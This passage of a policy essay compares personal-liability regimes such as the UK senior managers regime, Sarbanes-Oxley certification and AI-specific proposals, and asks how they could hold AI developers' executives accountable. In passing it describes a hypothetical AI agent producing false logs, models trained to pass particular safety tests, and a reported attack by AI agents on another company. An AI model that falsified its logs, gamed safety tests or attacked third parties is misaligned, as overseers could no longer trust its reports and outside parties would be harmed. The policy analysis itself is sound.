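Iain Hunter, former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, was fined £118,808. This was only the third successful action against a senior manager under the regime's conduct rules since 2016, according to JD Supra. It was the second case about reasonable steps, after Abarca's. The first action was a £642,430 fine in 2018 on Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, according to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*. Staley had tried to identify a whistleblower. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on him for misleading the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein.

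Most FCA investigations into senior managers end without a penalty. The FCA closed 32 between January 2022 and some point in 2024, according to figures it released under freedom of information law. In two of them, it dropped the suspected breaches of the regime during the investigation. Of the other 30, two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 in no formal action. The FCA opened 12 such investigations in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in the part of 2024 that the figures cover.

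Ocorian, a compliance consultancy, reports that the FCA had opened 98 investigations under its basic conduct rules by July 2025, and Mondaq (2025) reports that 22 were still open. These figures cover junior staff as well as executives, because the rules apply to almost everyone in a financial firm. FCA investigations of all kinds that closed in 2023/24 had lasted 42 months on average, long enough for an AI developer to release several generations of models.

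Bovill, another consultancy, had earlier calculated that 1.5% of investigations led to enforcement, and accused the regulators of failing to use their powers, according to Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*. More than half of those investigations were still open, so the rate could still rise. But the regime covers about 48,000 firms, and a senior manager who reads the public record would reasonably conclude that a fine is very unlikely.

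### Did bankers behave differently?

The best-known evidence for the regime is people's opinions of it. In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said it had improved behaviour in the industry. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. The PRA admitted that a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates is hard to interpret. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than a tenth of about 1,500 institutions.

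Bank employees had less reason to please the regulator. In the Banking Standards Board's survey, the share who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But the survey also covered more employees by 2019, so some of the increase may come from a change in who answered.

The PRA's records of what firms did are less encouraging. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 incidents that led them to cut the variable pay of someone responsible. But separate rules on bankers' pay were already in force, and the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added anything. Firms also have to tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, across roughly 7,850 senior roles. This may be because senior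 managers behaved very well or because firms avoided disciplining them formally.

Approval before appointment also looks lenient if judged by rejections alone. The PRA received 1,360 applications in the year to September 2020 and had never formally rejected one. But firms withdrew 98, and some of those candidates may have dropped out after learning that they would fail.

The most useful change may be that supervisors, when they write to banks, increasingly ask which senior manager will fix a particular problem. Sam Woods, who ran the PRA at the time, described this in 2018 as asking who "is on the hook". A bank can name that manager years before anyone opens an investigation. Nobody has measured how many failures this prevents, and the figures include no comparison with similar banks outside the regime.

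### Why Britain is now cutting the regime back

In July 2025 the British government and both regulators proposed to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. The first changes took effect in April 2026, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026).

The biggest cut is to the Certification Regime, which requires firms to confirm every year that certain staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that some firms carry out thousands of these assessments and that several regard the certificate as a formality. The government intends to remove the requirement from legislation. It would also repeal the detailed statutory provisions on senior managers' written responsibilities and let the regulators set their own rules.

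On 22 October 2026, UK regulators proposed ending certification for about 139,000 people (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). Firms could also fill some senior jobs by notifying the regulators, without waiting for approval. The FCA expects firms to save £229.9 million a year, but concedes that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could be appointed.

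The reforms would keep the duty to take reasonable steps. The government is removing checks on junior staff and appointment paperwork, so the reforms are poor evidence that holding senior people accountable has failed.

### Crimes under the Online Safety Act

Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates social networks and search engines, managers can go to prison. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can order a company to provide information and to name a senior manager who can make sure it complies. If the company then commits an offence, such as ignoring the order or giving false information, a named manager who did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it is also guilty. The more serious of these offences carry up to two years in prison.

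Under the Act, Ofcom can also order a company to correct certain failures to protect children, and disobeying without a reasonable excuse is a crime. An officer who agreed to the disobedience, or whose neglect led to it, commits the crime too.

A manager is therefore not guilty merely because a child was harmed or the company's safety systems were poor. Ofcom has already told the company what to do, so she has fair warning. The power to demand information is especially relevant to AI, because Ofcom can make a company generate information it does not have. If an AI regulator could order Larkfield to test its agent for false logs, the chief executive could not protect herself by deciding not to test.

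The threat is weaker when the managers live abroad. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring a request for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court. The largest AI developers have staff and customers in Britain, so they would find a British order much harder to ignore.

### What signing the accounts achieved

After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify, with each annual and quarterly report, that they have reviewed the report, that as far as they know it contains no important falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to twenty if they do so wilfully.

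However, an executive's signature on a false report does not prove that the executive knew it was false. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to stand trial for falsely certifying financial reports. Five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over a fraud of about $2.7 billion, and some testified against him, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. In 2009 an Alabama judge in a shareholder derivative suit, applying the lower standard of proof for civil cases, ordered him to pay the company about $2.9 billion.

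Under another part of the Act, the chief executive and finance chief must give back a year's bonuses and profits from selling the company's shares if misconduct forces it to correct its accounts, even if they did not know of the misconduct. A federal appeals court held in SEC v. Jensen (2016) that the misconduct need not be their own. Another held in Cohen v. Viray (2010) that the company cannot reimburse them.

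A similar rule could cover bonuses for releasing AI models. In the earlier example, Larkfield's chief executive stood to earn $20 million from a launch with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, and expected lawsuits to cost her $10,000. Losing the bonus after a disaster would add $200,000 to her expected cost. The rule could also work without a disaster if she had to return the bonus whenever a regulator found that she had skipped a required test.

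Research on the effects of Sarbanes-Oxley is mixed. The accounting scholars Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that companies manipulated accounting estimates more and more until 2002, then less after the Act. But companies increasingly met their profit targets in other ways, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Congress changed the rules for auditors at the same time, and the scandals had frightened executives, so their signatures on the accounts may explain little of either trend.

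In the summer of 2002, regulators ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate, which allowed a narrower test using share prices. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that bank shares rose when chief executives swore to the accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues studied companies more generally and found no share price reaction.

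If executives had to certify safety test results, some might stop misreporting them and instead train models to pass those particular tests. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance. An earlier version made a false statement perjury, but legislators removed all criminal penalties before passing the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it.

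### Senator Warren's negligence bill

Senator Elizabeth Warren's Corporate Executive Accountability Act of 2019 would have applied to executives of companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. An executive who negligently allowed a violation, or failed to prevent one, could have gone to prison for up to a year, or three years for a second offence. The bill never reached a vote.

It covered crimes by the company, and also civil violations that affected the health, safety, finances or personal data of at least 1% of the people in the country or in any one state. In Wyoming, that is fewer than 6,000 people. Executives could also have been held liable if their company broke the law again while under an earlier judgment.

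The bill required only negligence, so an executive could not have escaped liability by avoiding bad news. But it applied only after a violation, so it would have added nothing if Larkfield's release broke no law. The bill counted settlements with regulators as well as judgments, so an executive who feared prison might have made her company fight a case it ought to settle.

### Proposals for AI companies

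*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new crime in response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser, argues that no existing offence fits, because an AI agent has no guilty mind and is not an employee. The new offence would be modelled on Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a set threshold. The company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence would cover tests like OpenAI's.

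Slabe's proposed offence would apply only to the company. He argues that a conviction also hurts officers' careers and reputations, but a chief executive who controls the shareholder vote could keep her job. He cites the Park line of cases as precedent, though the courts in those cases convicted individuals. In Australia he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences under which officers can get up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death. A legislature that liked his proposal could make officers liable in the same way.

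Leo Strine, the former Delaware chief justice, concentrates on compensation. Besides the board committee described earlier, he wants companies that use AI to pay for the harm it causes, at least at first, even if nobody proves they were at fault. Later, a company might have a defence if it could show with reliable evidence that its system was safer than human decision-making alone. He also worries that companies will put AI into subsidiaries with little money. In that case, he would have courts pass liability up the chain of ownership until they found a company that could pay. If none could, the individual investors would have to.

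Making shareholders personally liable would remove part of the protection of limited liability. Founders would be liable through their shares, but a hired chief executive who approved a reckless release and owned few shares might pay less than an investor who knew nothing about the release.

California's and New York's frontier AI laws penalise only companies, as do the fines in the European Union's AI Act. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is more like the British regime because developers that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise to define who oversees severe risks and who manages them. But the people given these responsibilities are not personally liable under the code if they fail to carry them out.

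Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. According to Slabe, it would require transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits, which are duties for companies. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes more personal accountability, though not through a law. Developers would state publicly who can stop a release. If they deployed a system despite a serious warning and it caused harm, they would name the person or body responsible for the decision.

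### The designs compared

| Design | Who is named | What they must do | State of mind | Can someone else pay? | Punishable before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Each senior manager, with written duties | Take reasonable steps to control their area | Carelessness | Not the fine; legal costs, yes | Yes |
| Online Safety Act | A manager named to Ofcom; for some offences, any officer at fault | Make sure the company obeys Ofcom's orders | Failure to take reasonable steps; consent or neglect | Not prison; criminal fines, generally not | Yes |
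| Sarbanes-Oxley | Chief executive and finance chief | Certify accounts and controls | Knowledge for the crime; none for returning bonuses | Not prison; the company cannot reimburse bonuses | Yes, for a false certificate |
| Warren's bill | Executives of companies with over $1 billion in revenue | Prevent violations | Negligence | Not prison | Sometimes, but only after a case against the company |
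| Slabe's offence | Nobody | The company takes reasonable precautions | None, but reasonable precautions are a defence | Criminal fines, generally not | No |
| Strine's liability rule | Nobody; investors may have to pay | The company pays for harm | None at first | Yes, if an insurer will cover AI | No |

The British regime has advantages for a misaligned model that nobody has yet caught misbehaving, because executives gain nothing by staying ignorant and the regulator can act before an accident. But it depends on a regulator with enough staff and expertise to ask good questions. If a legislature copied only the requirement to put executives' responsibilities in writing, that would still help families who sue, because plaintiffs often struggle to show which executive was in charge of a decision.

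### Scapegoats, paperwork and caution

An AI company could name its head of safety as the responsible person and let everyone else blame that person. The TSB case shows why this worries people, since regulators fined the chief information officer and not the chief executive. At Larkfield it would be unfair, because the head of safety reported the false logs and recommended a delay, and the board overruled her.

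A law can avoid this by giving each duty to someone with the power to carry it out. Larkfield's head of safety would answer for honest testing and prompt reporting, and the chief executive for the decision to release. *Who Can Say No?* similarly distinguishes the power to stop a system from the power to recommend stopping it. It suggests a rule like the one for rocket launches, where a single "no-go" is enough to stop the launch. A head of safety with that veto would share responsibility for approving a release, so she would also need pay that did not depend on the release date and protection from dismissal.

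Another objection is that managers would protect themselves with paperwork. A survey described in *SMCR*, by the banks' trade association UK Finance, found that many senior managers understood their responsibilities, but some respondents thought the regime had made people focus on recording decisions and neglect the wider culture. The complaint is fair, and the annual certificates support it. But those certificates cover well over 100,000 people, while a law for AI developers might name ten people at each of a few companies. If a regulator could question those ten and rerun their tests, it would be harder to satisfy with meeting minutes alone.

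Developers might also argue that nobody knows which steps are reasonable when experts disagree about how to test a model. This is a serious objection to fining an executive for choosing the wrong test, but a much weaker one if she did not read the results, left a known fault unfixed, or had no way of hearing from her engineers. A regulator could start by penalizing those failures and add technical standards as researchers agree on them.

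Strict rules could make it harder to hire good people. Some firms told the PRA that caution might lead them to appoint managers similar to the previous ones, and banks were nervous about hiring anyone whose reference included an adverse comment. The PRA says the initial nervousness has faded, but with so few fines, that may be only because managers learned how small the risk was.
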